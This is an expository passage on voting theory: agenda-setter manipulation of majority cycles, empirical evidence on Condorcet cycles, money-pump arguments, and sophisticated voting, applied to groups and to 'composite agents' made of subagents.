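A small composite agent gets no protection from this. Nine subagents have only 126 majorities of exactly five, so the setter can check each one, in any number of dimensions. If the current option is outside the region enclosed by a majority's five ideal points, the nearest point in that region is closer to all five ideal points than the current option is, so those five subagents will vote for it.

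Measuring how well protected a group is can be harder than exploiting it. *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (2019) gives a method for finding the yolk without first working out all the median lines. A common shortcut uses linear programming and checks only some of the median lines, so it can underestimate the yolk's size. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) proves that for an odd number of voters in a plane, the shortcut's radius is at least half the true one. Relying on the shortcut could therefore underestimate a setter's reach by up to a factor of two, and in other cases the error can be arbitrarily large.

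### A setter who is unsure of preferences

All these calculations start from known ideal points. Martin and colleagues ask what happens if each ideal point could be anywhere within some margin of error of its estimated position. If the margin is at least r, some option exists that no proposal is certain to beat. They have in mind a planner who changes the default only when a majority is certain to approve, but the result applies equally to a setter who wants guaranteed wins.

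The setter can be sure of a member's vote only if every possible position of that member's ideal point is on the proposal's side of the perpendicular bisector. The bisector therefore has to stop short of the median line by more than the margin of error, m, and the proposal has to stop short of the mirror image by more than 2m. A guaranteed vote can then move the group outward by at most 2(r − m), instead of 2r. In the triangle, a margin of 0.1 lowers this limit from 2.31 to 2.11, which hardly helps the members. With a margin of 1.15 or more, the setter has no guaranteed way to move the group from the centre.

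A setter willing to risk failed proposals can do better. When the setter chooses proposals one vote at a time, a failed proposal leaves the current option in force, and the setter can try another. If individual votes are visible, each one also shows which side of a known line that member's ideal point is on. With enough attempts, the setter could narrow down the ideal points during the voting. Uncertainty therefore protects the members much better if the setter can make only a few proposals or if a failed one leaves the setter worse off.

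## How often cycles occur and agendas decide outcomes among people

Researchers hardly ever find majority cycles in large elections with a few candidates. Cycles seem more common in small groups choosing among many options, though there is less evidence about these groups. Experiments show that an agenda can decide what a committee chooses, but most of these effects don't depend on cycles.

### When every ranking is equally likely

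The simplest way to estimate the chance of a cycle is to assume that each member is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, regardless of the others' rankings. Economists call this assumption *impartial culture*. Three options have six possible rankings, so three members can hold them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle arises if one member ranks a over b over c, another b over c over a, and the third c over a over b. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the members, and the cycle in the opposite direction adds six more. The chance is therefore 12 in 216, or 1 in 18.

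With very many members, the chance of a cycle rises to about 8.8%. It would be 25% if the three majority votes were independent coin tosses, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. The chance is lower because each member's preferences are consistent, which links the three votes.

More options make trouble more likely. The table gives the chance, under impartial culture, that no option beats all the others.

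| Options | Three members | Very many members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

With ten options and very many members, the chance is about half.

Impartial culture is a poor model of real groups because it assumes that the population is exactly tied on every pair of options, so random sampling alone decides which majorities appear. If instead 52% of a population prefer a to b, 52% prefer b to c and 52% prefer a to c, a random sample of 10,000 voters will almost always have the same three majorities, and so no cycle. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved in 2003 that, for three options and a very large group, any departure from impartial culture lowers the chance of a cycle, unless the population's majority preferences are cyclic.

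The spatial model leads to a similar result when voters' ideal points follow a normal distribution. In *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, Song (2021) explains that the chance of a cycle among a fixed set of candidates then approaches zero as voters are added, because a candidate closer to the centre always ends up with more votes than one farther away. Song reports that Tideman and Plassmann fitted such a model to real elections and surveys, and found cycles in 0.53% of simulated elections with 1,000 voters. These arguments rely on large numbers of voters, so they give little reason to expect cycles to be rare in a committee of five.

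### Elections with a few candidates

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which is not enough to detect a cycle. Researchers therefore use ranked ballots, or surveys in which people rate every party or candidate. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines ranked ballots from three countries. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses post-election surveys from 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election.

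| Elections | Source | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | Todd and Volić | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | Todd and Volić | 328 | 0 |
| National parliamentary elections | Barbaro and Kurella | 212 | 0 |
| Presidential elections | Barbaro and Kurella | 41 | 1 |

The one presidential case is Peru in 2011, and the cycle disappears when Barbaro and Kurella weight the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Cycles were also rare among parties and candidates below the winner. Across all the elections, they checked 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found five cycles. Song found 206 cycles, including some with ties, in 181,579 sets of three German politicians, or about 0.1%.

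An older literature survey, Van Deemen's 2014 review, found a much higher rate, with no Condorcet winner in 25 of 265 elections (9.4%). That figure probably overstates the frequency, since a researcher who finds a cycle has more reason to publish than one who doesn't. The reviewed studies also mixed national electorates with small committees.

Close results alone don't produce cycles, as the Dutch election of 2017 shows. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 votes, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 8. If both results had gone the other way while D66 still beat GroenLinks, there would have been a cycle. But the only strict ranking that supports both reversals is GroenLinks over VVD over D66, with the left first and the centre last, and just 50 respondents held it. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties,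 and Barbaro and Kurella argue that approximate single-peakedness like this is enough to prevent cycles.

Cycles occasionally occur in practice. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A 2021 Minneapolis council election had a three-candidate cycle whose narrowest margin was 15 votes. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found another in a poll of Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

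All these data concern a few fixed candidates, whereas McKelvey's theorem assumes the setter can propose any point in a space. Barbaro and Kurella found that voters' ratings usually varied along two or three dimensions, which is enough for the theorem to apply if the options are not limited to existing parties. So even when there is no cycle among five parties, a setter who could write new party platforms might still create one.

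### Small groups with many options

Composite agents are likely to resemble committees more than electorates, and small groups seem to lack a Condorcet winner more often than electorates do. Todd and Volić also analysed 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and about 26% had no Condorcet winner. The polls that did have one averaged 33 ballots and nine options.

Some of that 26% must be ties, which are common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that includes sports results and city rankings as well as political elections. One option beat all the others in 86% of cases, and at least one option was unbeaten in a further 8%. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, which can happen only if there is a cycle. That share varied across the collection and was 35% among the city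 rankings.

Judging panels also have few voters and many options. *Condorcet cycles*, a page on a website that campaigns for a rival voting method, reports that judges' scores contained cycles in at least 22 of the 48 top skating events of 1998. A cycle among skaters in the middle of the ranking counts towards that total, so some of those events may still have had a clear winner.

Evidence from actual committees is scarce because members seldom write down full rankings. Dobra (1983), in *Why so much stability?*, collected 32 votes for which rankings were available. Twenty-eight had a Condorcet winner, one had a full cycle, and three had a near-cycle involving a tie. Eighteen of the votes came from a single experiment and six from one university class, and Dobra thought a proper statistical test would need at least ten times as many cases.

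The full cycle occurred when ten members of an economics department chose a four-person committee from seven candidates. Nobody noticed it until after the meeting, and nobody appears to have tried to exploit it. In one of the near-cycles, 14 voting members of another department were deciding whether to hire candidate A, candidate B or both. Hiring both beat hiring B by nine votes to five, B beat A by eight to six, and hiring both tied with A. The non-voting chairman, whose own favourite was B, then announced that the department had chosen B. If one voter had swapped the last two places in their ranking, the tie would have become a full cycle. The chairman could exploit the near-cycle without a sequence of votes, because the department's preferences gave no clear answer and the chairman had the final say.

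### Riker, Mackie and the US Congress

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles had shaped important decisions in American history. In the 1840s, for example, Congress considered paying Mexico as part of a settlement of the Mexican-American War. Members could approve the money, approve it with an amendment banning slavery in any land acquired from Mexico (the Wilmot Proviso), or do nothing. Riker claimed that these three options formed a majority cycle.

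In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie examined this case and Riker's other examples and argued that none was a cycle. The dispute is hard to settle from voting records alone. A roll call records how members voted on one pair of options, but not how they ranked all three, so both sides have to infer the missing preferences from speeches, party membership and other votes. Members may also have voted strategically, so even the recorded votes may not show what they wanted.

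Levmore (2005), in *Public Choice Defended*, accepts for the sake of argument that Mackie is right about every case, but replies that Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles. Party discipline restricts the options that reach a vote, and members vote yes or no on one motion at a time and can usually ask to vote separately on the parts of a combined proposal. Levmore expects cycles to be most common in informal groups, such as a family or a class choosing an exam format, and least common in legislatures. That ordering fits the data on elections and small polls, though Levmore supports it mainly with everyday experience.

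Levmore also describes how an opponent might create a cycle where none exists. Suppose a legislature is choosing which of three countries should receive $1 billion in aid, and Egypt beats Greece and Turkey. Someone who opposes aid to Egypt could propose giving Egypt the money on condition that it be spent in the United States, or raising the sum to $1.2 billion. Levmore argues that some such proposal will eventually split the majority unless the members are extremely alike. Mackie answers that a cycle among nearly identical options does little harm. That is reasonable if the group stops at one of those options, but the triangle example shows how an agenda setter can leave everyone much worse off through a series of votes that each benefit a majority slightly.

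The historical cases are therefore little evidence that cycles have often determined what legislatures do. They also can't show that a legislature without these parties and procedures would be free of cycles.

### The flying club

Experimenters don't have to reconstruct preferences in laboratory committees, because they can pay members different amounts for different outcomes. The best-known work of this kind began with a real decision in a large flying club, whose members included Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how the club was to choose a new fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. A few hundred possible fleets were under discussion, and members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club ended up with the fleet they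 wanted.

Plott and Levine used an agenda that divided the remaining fleets into groups according to some feature, and members voted on which group to keep rather than choosing between complete fleets. They later tested similar agendas in laboratory committees whose members knew their own payoffs but not each other's. Different agendas could produce different decisions even when the members' preferences stayed the same. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but said they didn't yet know how wide the range of those circumstances was.

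An agenda of this kind can change the outcome even when there is no cycle. The three bears from the first section have single-peaked preferences and a Condorcet winner, warm porridge. Suppose the setter first asks them to choose between warm porridge and "a more definite temperature", meaning hot or cold. Papa's favourite is hot and Mama's is cold, so if each bear votes for the group that contains its favourite, warm loses by two votes to one. Papa and Baby then choose hot over cold, so hot wins without a direct vote against warm, which it would have lost.

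This trick works only if Mama doesn't know what the others want. If she knew that hot would win the second vote, she would support warm in the first, since hot is her last choice. An agenda setter can exploit a cycle even when the members know each other's preferences, as long as they vote sincerely.

Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, took the approach that relies on ignorance much further. Ten people had to choose one of 15 options. An administrator who knew something about their preferences wanted a particular option to win, but could not remove options or pay for votes. Instead, the administrator divided the people and options between two subcommittees, picked the chairs and set each subcommittee's default. Each subcommittee chose an option by majority vote, and the whole group then voted between the two choices.

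The group tended to choose the administrator's target, and the participants considered the process fair. The administrator gave each subcommittee a stable choice, which avoided cycles instead of exploiting them. An option that would beat the target in the full group can be eliminated early if it goes to a subcommittee whose members dislike it. Plott and Merlob suggest that the method may work only if members don't know the administrator's purpose.

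### Committees without a setter

In 1978 Morris Fiorina and Plott reported experiments in which committees of five chose a point on a plane, and any member could propose any point. Each member had an ideal point and earned more money the better the final choice was for them. The committee started from a distant default, adopted a proposed change if a majority voted for it, and finished when a majority agreed to stop.

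In some committees, Fiorina and Plott arranged the ideal points so that one option was unbeaten. When the payments were large enough to matter, the decisions clustered near it. They then moved the ideal points so that every option could be beaten, but the decisions still clustered in the central area. Plott and Merlob list several later experiments, published between 1984 and 1991, that replicated and extended the finding that committees tend to choose an unbeaten option when there is one.

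Outcomes clustered even when no option was unbeaten. This fits the earlier result that two suitable proposals can always bring a group back towards the centre, since anyone in these committees could make such proposals. The experiments are good evidence that a group with open proposals doesn't drift away from the centre by itself. They are much weaker evidence about a group with a single agenda setter, because nobody in them had the power to prevent a vote on a central proposal.

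### When members trade votes

Agendas can also matter because members return favours. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, put 225 people into committees of three that voted on three proposals in turn. Every proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Members knew all the payoffs and had new partners each round.

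The payoffs hide a familiar cycle. Call the members A, B and C, and compare four of the possible results.

| Proposals passed | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A's and B's | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| A's only | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row beats the one above it by two votes to one, yet everyone prefers the first row to the last. The members rank the four results exactly as in the four-option example, where passing all three proposals corresponds to z and passing none corresponds to w. But here the committee voted once on each proposal and could not go round the cycle. Purely selfish members would reject every proposal, because each one hurts two of the three members, and everyone would end up with nothing.

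Many participants voted against their immediate interests, apparently hoping that others would do the same for them. They did this more often on earlier proposals. When a chair set the order and all votes were public, members supported proposals that would lose them points 75% of the time if the proposal came first, 51% if it came second and 28% if it came third. With secret ballots, the figures were 45%, 32% and 20%. Members voting on the last proposal can't hope for later favours, so they would support one that loses them points only out of gratitude or generosity.

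Chairs took advantage of this. They put their own proposal first 61% of the time and last only 8%, putting it first more often as the game went on. Most members did not punish them enough to make this unprofitable. Early proposals still did better when a computer picked the order at random, so the advantage came from the position and not from deference to the chair.

These experiments show that people respond to agendas in ways that a setter can predict and use. But none of them had a setter lead a committee step by step round a cycle to an outcome that all its members liked less than the one they started with. They therefore don't show whether people would keep accepting such a series of votes or stop once they saw where it was going.

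### One person as a committee of criteria

A person who weighs several criteria might also choose as a committee does, by picking the option that is better on most of them. In 1954 Kenneth May, who had proved the theorem about majority rule between two options, tested this by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
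|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The partners' rankings on the three criteria match the members' rankings in the three-option cycle. Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. A student who always picks the partner that is better on two of the three criteria will therefore choose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

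Seventeen of the 62 students had cyclic preferences, all in the predicted direction. The other 45 gave consistent rankings. Of these, 21 ranked the partners in order of intelligence and 12 in order of looks, as if they had used only that criterion. The class as a whole also had a majority cycle, preferring x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29.

May's result shows that people can make circular choices where majority voting among criteria would produce them. It doesn't show that they made those choices by anything like a vote, because careless or undecided answers could produce a similar number of cycles. Suppose that the students had no stable rankings and answered each question independently, with probabilities matching the class totals. The chance of the predicted cycle would be 39/62 × 57/62 × 33/62, or about 31%. About 19 students would then show the predicted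 cycle and one would show the opposite cycle, whereas May found 17 and none. The fact that all the cycles ran in the predicted direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the opposite cycle requires preferring z to y, which only five students did.

Students might also have ignored small differences. Someone who treats "very intelligent" and "intelligent" as equal, but counts the larger gap between "very intelligent" and "fairly intelligent", uses different criteria for different pairs, which can lead to circular choices without any vote. Or students may have focused on whichever contrast was most striking in each pair.

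Further experiments could separate these explanations. Asking the same students again would show whether the same people repeat the same cycle, which would not be expected if their answers were random. Changing the size of the differences between partners would test the voting explanation more directly. Someone who chooses by majority vote among criteria considers only which partner is better on each one, so making y much poorer without changing the order on any criterion should not affect their choices.

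## From a voting cycle to a money pump

Seventeen of the students in May's experiment preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Philosophers have long argued that anyone with preferences like these is open to a *money pump*, a series of offers they would accept one by one and end up paying for something they could have kept for free. An agent that decides by majority vote can have the same circular preferences, so the argument may apply to it too. However, the members of a group who vote for a trade may not be the ones who pay for it.

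### The pump against one person

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor negotiating with a dean over three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth a small cut in pay, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to switch to C, $20 more to switch to B, and $20 more to switch back to A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

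The standard version has only one payment. The person trades A for C, then C for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, such as A minus a little money, which Gustafsson calls a *souring* of A. The last trade relies on the assumption that anyone who strictly prefers A to B does so by some margin, and would therefore pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get A instead of B. Without that assumption, people with circular preferences could protect themselves by never paying for anything.

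The person in this version chooses *myopically*, judging each offer as if it were the only choice they would ever make. Sincere voting is the equivalent for a group. Gustafsson doesn't find the standard version very convincing, because someone who knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and stop accepting them. He therefore constructs pumps that work on people with foresight. This section assumes that members vote sincerely, and the next considers members who look ahead.

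### The same pump against a group

To work against a group, the pump needs five premises.

- The group accepts any trade that a majority favours.
- A majority that favours a trade will still favour it at some small fee.
- The offers come one after another, and the group can trade again after each.
- Someone is able to make the offers.
- The fee is a loss to the group.

A group that follows majority rule accepts any trade a majority favours, as long as its members vote sincerely and it carries out its decisions. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, describes a cycle as a situation in which, whatever the group chooses, some voters have the power to replace it with something they like more. They may not use that power, because they get tired of voting or because they trade votes as Fischbacher and Schudy's participants did. But a composite agent that simply counts its subagents' votes on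 every offer would accept each one that a majority favours.

The premise about the fee follows from the matching assumption about individuals. Each supporter of a trade prefers the new option by some margin. Since there are finitely many supporters, the smallest margin is above zero, and a fee that costs each supporter less than that won't change any votes. The fee may have to be very small. In the triangle example, nobody gained more than about a hundredth of a unit from a move they voted for, which leaves little room for a fee. The setter could make room for a larger fee by proposing shorter moves, but these would take the group less far. If members also ignore gains below some threshold, as in Tovey's model, their gain after the fee must exceed that threshold.

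The money pump assumes that the agent can trade its options in sequence. Gustafsson accepts that this is a substantial assumption, since some outcomes can't occur in the order the pump requires. For example, an agent that has spent its free hour asleep can't exchange the sleep for a meal. It can change its plans any number of times before the hour begins, so an agenda setter would have to make the offers then.

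The setter must also be able to deliver each option and have no competitors. The dean could charge $20 for contract A because nobody else could provide it. If someone else offered to return the group to its starting point for free, the setter couldn't charge for that step. The setter also takes some risk, because a group that stops halfway may be left with an option the setter would rather have kept. Gustafsson rejects one version of the pump for a similar reason. The exploiter cannot predict which option the person will end up with, and may have to give up something valuable to collect the fee.

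A group can lose money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose each change of decision costs money and proposals come up at random. In the three-option cycle, each option loses to one of the other two, so about half the proposals to replace the current option will pass. After 100 proposals, the group will have paid for about 50 changes and will still have one of the same three options.

Whether the fee is a loss to the group depends partly on who receives it. If the setter is a member, the fee only redistributes money within the group. If the setter is an outsider, the money leaves, but the group may still not be worse off after a single trade. Two members have gained something they wanted and one has lost something, and weighing the gains against the loss requires some measure of how much each member cares. The loss is beyond dispute only if every member ends up worse off than at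 the start.

### Three kinds of harm

In the four-option example, the setter leads the group from z to y, then to x, then to w, which every member ranks immediately below z. The setter can harm the group in three ways along this route.

One way to exploit the group is to steer it to an outcome the agenda setter prefers. If the setter wanted y, they could stop the voting after the first vote. Member 1 would drop from their first choice to their last, but members 2 and 3 would both be better off, so it isn't clear that the group as a whole would be harmed.

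If voting continues to w, the outcome is Pareto-dominated, which can happen without anyone paying anything. But if w is z minus a fee, the group has already been money-pumped.

The setter can also offer to return the group from w to z for a fee. All three members will vote for this if the fee is small enough. The group is then back at its original option with less money, and the setter can repeat the process.

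A setter can lead a group to a bad outcome and then charge to bring it back. After three votes in the triangle example, members 1, 2 and 3 were 2.31, 6.02 and 3.80 units farther from their ideal points than at the start. Suppose each would pay $1 for every unit closer to their ideal point, and they split any fee equally. Members 2 and 3 will vote to return to the centre as long as each share is below $3.80, so the setter can charge almost $11.40. Leading the group farther out first would raise the price. McKelvey's theorem puts no limit on how far out the setter can go, so the fee is limited only by what the members can afford.

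*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) treats money pumps and agenda manipulation as separate penalties for circular choice, and points out that majority rule is vulnerable to both. It also considers a stopping rule that eliminates an option as soon as another beats it. This stops the money pump because the group cannot return to an earlier option, but the order of the votes still decides which option survives, as it did in the three-option cycle.

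The stopping rule can do more damage in the four-option example. It eliminates z when y wins the first vote. Once the group reaches w, the rule saves it from paying to return to z, but also leaves it stuck with a Pareto-dominated outcome, since every member would vote to go back.

### Who pays the fee

Suppose first that members have their own money and only those who vote for a trade pay for it. Each will pay $1 for any move up their own ranking. One trip around the four-option cycle then costs the members $9 in total.

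| Trade | Members who vote for it and pay | Setter receives |
|---|---|---|
| z to y | 2, 3 | $2 |
| y to x | 1, 2 | $2 |
| x to w | 1, 3 | $2 |
| w to z | 1, 2, 3 | $3 |

On each trip around the cycle, one vote leaves each member much worse off, and the member then pays three times to get back to where they started. If the members start with $30 each and stay willing to pay, the agenda setter can take all $90 in ten trips, or 40 votes.

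Gustafsson's main assumption is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The group could have kept z by refusing every trade. Member 1 couldn't, because members 2 and 3 outvoted member 1 on the first trade. Members 2 and 3 could each have kept z by voting against y. So the group can pay for something it could have kept for free even when not every member could have kept it. A later section discusses whether that makes the group irrational.

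The setter can charge more if all members share the fee equally, although that may seem fairer than charging only the supporters. Suppose two members of a group of three support a trade, and the less enthusiastic of them would pay up to $3 for it. If only the supporters split the fee equally, it has to be less than $6. If all three members pay equal shares, it can be almost $9, because the member who voted against the trade covers a third of it. In a group of nine with five supporters, each willing to pay at least $3, the corresponding limits are $15 and $27.

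If the fee comes from a common purse, the result depends on how much the supporters care about the money in it. If each expects an equal share of the purse, they will vote as they would if they were splitting the fee. If they expect to get little from it, they may accept almost any fee.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe someone who knows nothing about computers and decides to buy whichever model most consumer publications recommend, but the publications' majority preferences turn out to be circular. If this person paid to exchange their computer whenever a majority favoured another model, they would bear the whole cost, and the publications, which cast the votes, would lose nothing. Bar-Hillel and Margalit also mention a board of directors whose only aim is to improve the company's finances. Its members would have every reason to take the full fee into account, even though they wouldn't pay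 it themselves.

A composite agent could resemble either case. A subagent that wants only sleep has no reason to vote against a fee unless the money could buy more sleep. If none of the subagents expects to use the money, they will ignore its loss when they vote, even though the agent as a whole may need it later.

Shared goals can protect a group from a different kind of exploitation. *Bets on hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2011) discusses rational people who share goals and initial beliefs but receive different information and bet independently. The argument that a bookmaker can offer them a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, is flawed. *The puzzle of the hats* explains that in such situations the odds at which people should bet can differ from their degrees of belief. A player acting in the common interest therefore shouldn't always act on how things look from their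 own position. This doesn't help the members in the four-option example, who disagree about what they want.

### Emptying a common fund

The setter can take far more if the majority can make the outvoted member pay for everything. Suppose three members have equal shares in a $90 fund, and the setter starts with nothing. A majority can change anyone's share and pay the setter any amount, and each member cares only about their own share. The setter makes three proposals.

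| Division in force | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Setter | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $30 | $30 | $30 | $0 | |
| After the first vote | $31 | $31 | $0 | $28 | 1, 2 |
| After the second vote | $0 | $32 | $1 | $57 | 2, 3 |
| After the third vote | $1 | $0 | $2 | $87 | 1, 3 |

Every supporter gains $1 in each vote. The losing member loses $30 in the first vote, $31 in the second and $32 in the third. The losses total $93 and the gains total $6, so the setter keeps the $87 difference. If the setter offered each supporter one cent instead of a dollar, the setter would keep $89.97 over the three votes.

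The members rank these four divisions as in the four-option example, but with members 1 and 3 exchanged. The default is z, and the proposals are y, x and w, in that order. There is therefore a majority cycle, but the setter doesn't need to complete it. The setter's share rises with every vote, so the group never returns to an earlier division, and a rule against reviving rejected options would make no difference. The setter also doesn't need any money to begin with, because the other two members' gains come out of the losing member's share.

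All three members would now vote to restore the original division, but they can't vote back money that the setter has already taken. If the setter received the money only after voting closed, the members could still vote to return to $30 each. The setter would then need to end the voting before anyone proposed doing so, as in the earlier examples.

Ali and colleagues analyse a very similar problem, in which an agenda setter and any odd number of voters divide a dollar. In the solution they construct, each proposal takes everything from the richest voters, with the number of voters who lose money kept to at most one short of a majority. After two votes, only one voter has any money left, and the setter takes it in the third. The other voters accept proposals that leave them no better or worse off, so the setter doesn't have to offer them anything.

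Three votes are enough for the setter to take almost all the money, however many voters there are. If nine members have $10 each, the setter can take four members' shares in the first vote, four more in the second and the last one in the third. The setter can pay each supporter a cent per vote and still keep almost all of the $90. The protection that larger groups tend to have in the spatial model disappears when the majority can take money from the minority.

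A Condorcet winner among the group's ordinary options doesn't protect the group either. Ali and colleagues show that once payments can accompany a decision, every outcome except the setter's favourites has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. The three bears, for instance, have a stable majority for warm porridge. But if each bear has $30, the setter can win Mama's and Baby's votes by proposing to keep the porridge warm, take Papa's money, give Mama and Baby $1 each and keep the other $28.

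The setter succeeds only if a majority can take a member's share without that member's consent. If member 3 could refuse to give up their $30, the first proposal would fail. The setter must also be the only one who can make proposals. Otherwise, after the first vote, member 3 could offer member 1 a division of $32 for member 1, nothing for member 2 and $30 for member 3. Members 1 and 3 would both gain. The members might keep taking money from one another, but the setter would get no more of it.

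The fund could also be time. Suppose an agent has 90 free minutes, and its desires to eat, sleep and play have 30 minutes each. Someone who wants an errand done could make the same three proposals, in minutes instead of dollars, and get 87 of the 90 minutes. It would be very strange for a person to give up their free time this way, which is some reason to doubt that people's desires divide it by simple majority vote.

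## Whether members who look ahead are protected

In the examples so far, members vote sincerely, as if voting stopped after each proposal. Members who think about later votes are safer, but only under some procedures. If the setter announces the whole agenda in advance and each proposal in turn faces the current winner, far-sighted members never end up with an option they all rank below the default. They can end up with such an option if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote and everyone knows which vote will be the last.

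### Voting with later votes in mind

*Sophisticated voting* means voting for the side that leads to the better final outcome, given how later votes will go. Robin Farquharson analysed it in 1969, and McKelvey and Niemi (1978), in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, treated it as a game that voters can solve by *backward induction*, working from the last vote back to the first. Nothing follows the last vote, so members choose the option they prefer, and everyone can predict the result. At each earlier vote, members compare the final outcomes that the two sides lead to.

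In the four-option example, member 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y, member 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and member 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The default is z, and the setter ranks the options w, x, y, z. Suppose the setter announces the agenda y, x, w, which leads sincere voters to w.

At the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y or z, so if x wins the second vote, the group ends up with w. If y is in force by then, members 2 and 3 reject x because they prefer y to w, even though x is member 2's favourite. If z is still in force, all three reject x because they prefer z to w. The first vote therefore decides whether the group ends up with y or z, and y, the setter's third choice, wins.

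The setter can do better by announcing x first and then y. If x wins the first vote, it will also beat y, but if z wins, it will lose to y. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins with the votes of members 1 and 2. Member 1 likes z best but votes for x, because if z won the first vote, the group would end up with y, member 1's last choice.

### What a fixed agenda can reach

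An option X *covers* Y if X beats Y and everything that beats X also beats Y. In the example, z covers w, because z beats w, and y, the only option that beats z, also beats w. In the 1984 published version of *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Shepsle and Weingast proved that under majority rule, no agenda fixed in advance can lead fully strategic voters to an option that the default covers. When z is the default, the setter therefore can't get w, and x is the best available option.

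Their method for finding the outcome also shows why. It works backwards through the agenda, from the last option to enter the voting to the first, and keeps an option only if it beats every option already kept. The last one kept is the outcome. For the agenda y, x, w, the method keeps w, drops x because it loses to w, keeps y because it beats w, and drops z because it loses to y. The outcome is again y.

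Suppose some agenda containing z could produce w. Then w would have to beat every other option kept. Since z beats w, z can't have been kept, so some option that was kept must beat z. But everything that beats z also beats w, which contradicts w beating every other option kept.

If there are no ties, the setter can reach any option that the default doesn't cover. If the target beats the default, the setter proposes it alone. If the target loses to the default but beats another option that beats the default, the setter announces the target first and the other option second, as with x and y. Foresight limits the setter to two steps along a chain of majority preferences, so the setter can't reach w, which is three steps from z.

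This is enough to stop the basic money pump. If every member prefers the default to some option, the default covers that option, because anyone who prefers a third option to the default must also prefer it to the worse one. The setter can therefore never get the members to end up with the default minus a fee. But the guarantee holds only for comparisons with the default. If x is the default, the setter can propose w alone and win, even though everyone prefers z to w, because z never comes to a vote.

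A majority can still lose heavily when members look ahead. In the triangle example, the centre is z and the later stops are y, x and w. A setter who announces x and then y can therefore move the outcome from the centre to about (−2, 1.15), even with far-sighted members. Members 1 and 3 are then at least twice as far from their ideal points as they were at the centre, while member 2 gains at most a few hundredths of a unit.

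Feld and colleagues note that a fixed agenda can take sophisticated voters at most 4r farther from the yolk's centre than the default, however many proposals it contains. This is because no option can beat another that is more than 2r closer to the centre. Suppose Y is more than 4r farther out than the default. Anything that beats the default is at most 2r farther out than the default, so it is more than 2r closer to the centre than Y and beats Y too. The default therefore covers Y, and sophisticated voters will not end up at Y.

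This limit is loose for small groups. If members' ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the default is at the centre, the limit is 2 for three members, about 0.69 for nine and about 0.06 for 101. Shepsle and Weingast thought a setter could typically still get an outcome at or near the setter's ideal point, but Feld and colleagues point out that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters. A composite agent with three subagents would be in the same position as the groups in those examples.

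Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, considered a setter who must put every option on the agenda and can choose only the order. An option can then win under some order exactly when it is at the top of a chain in which each option beats all those below it, and nothing outside the chain beats everything in it. The options that can win are now called the *Banks set*. They are all uncovered, but not every uncovered option can win. In Banks's nine-option example, six options are uncovered and only five of them can win. In the four-option example, x, y and z can all win. Whenever there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options can win, so the order still matters.

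Memory can substitute for foresight. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*, describe a group that votes sincerely but adopts a proposal only if it beats the current option and every option the group has previously adopted. Starting from z, such a group would accept y, then reject x because it loses to z, and reject w because it loses to y. Across all possible orders of proposals, this process produces the same set of outcomes as sophisticated voting. Both Miller and colleagues and Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton found that the Banks set also appears when strategic members choose which options to propose.

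### A setter who decides between votes

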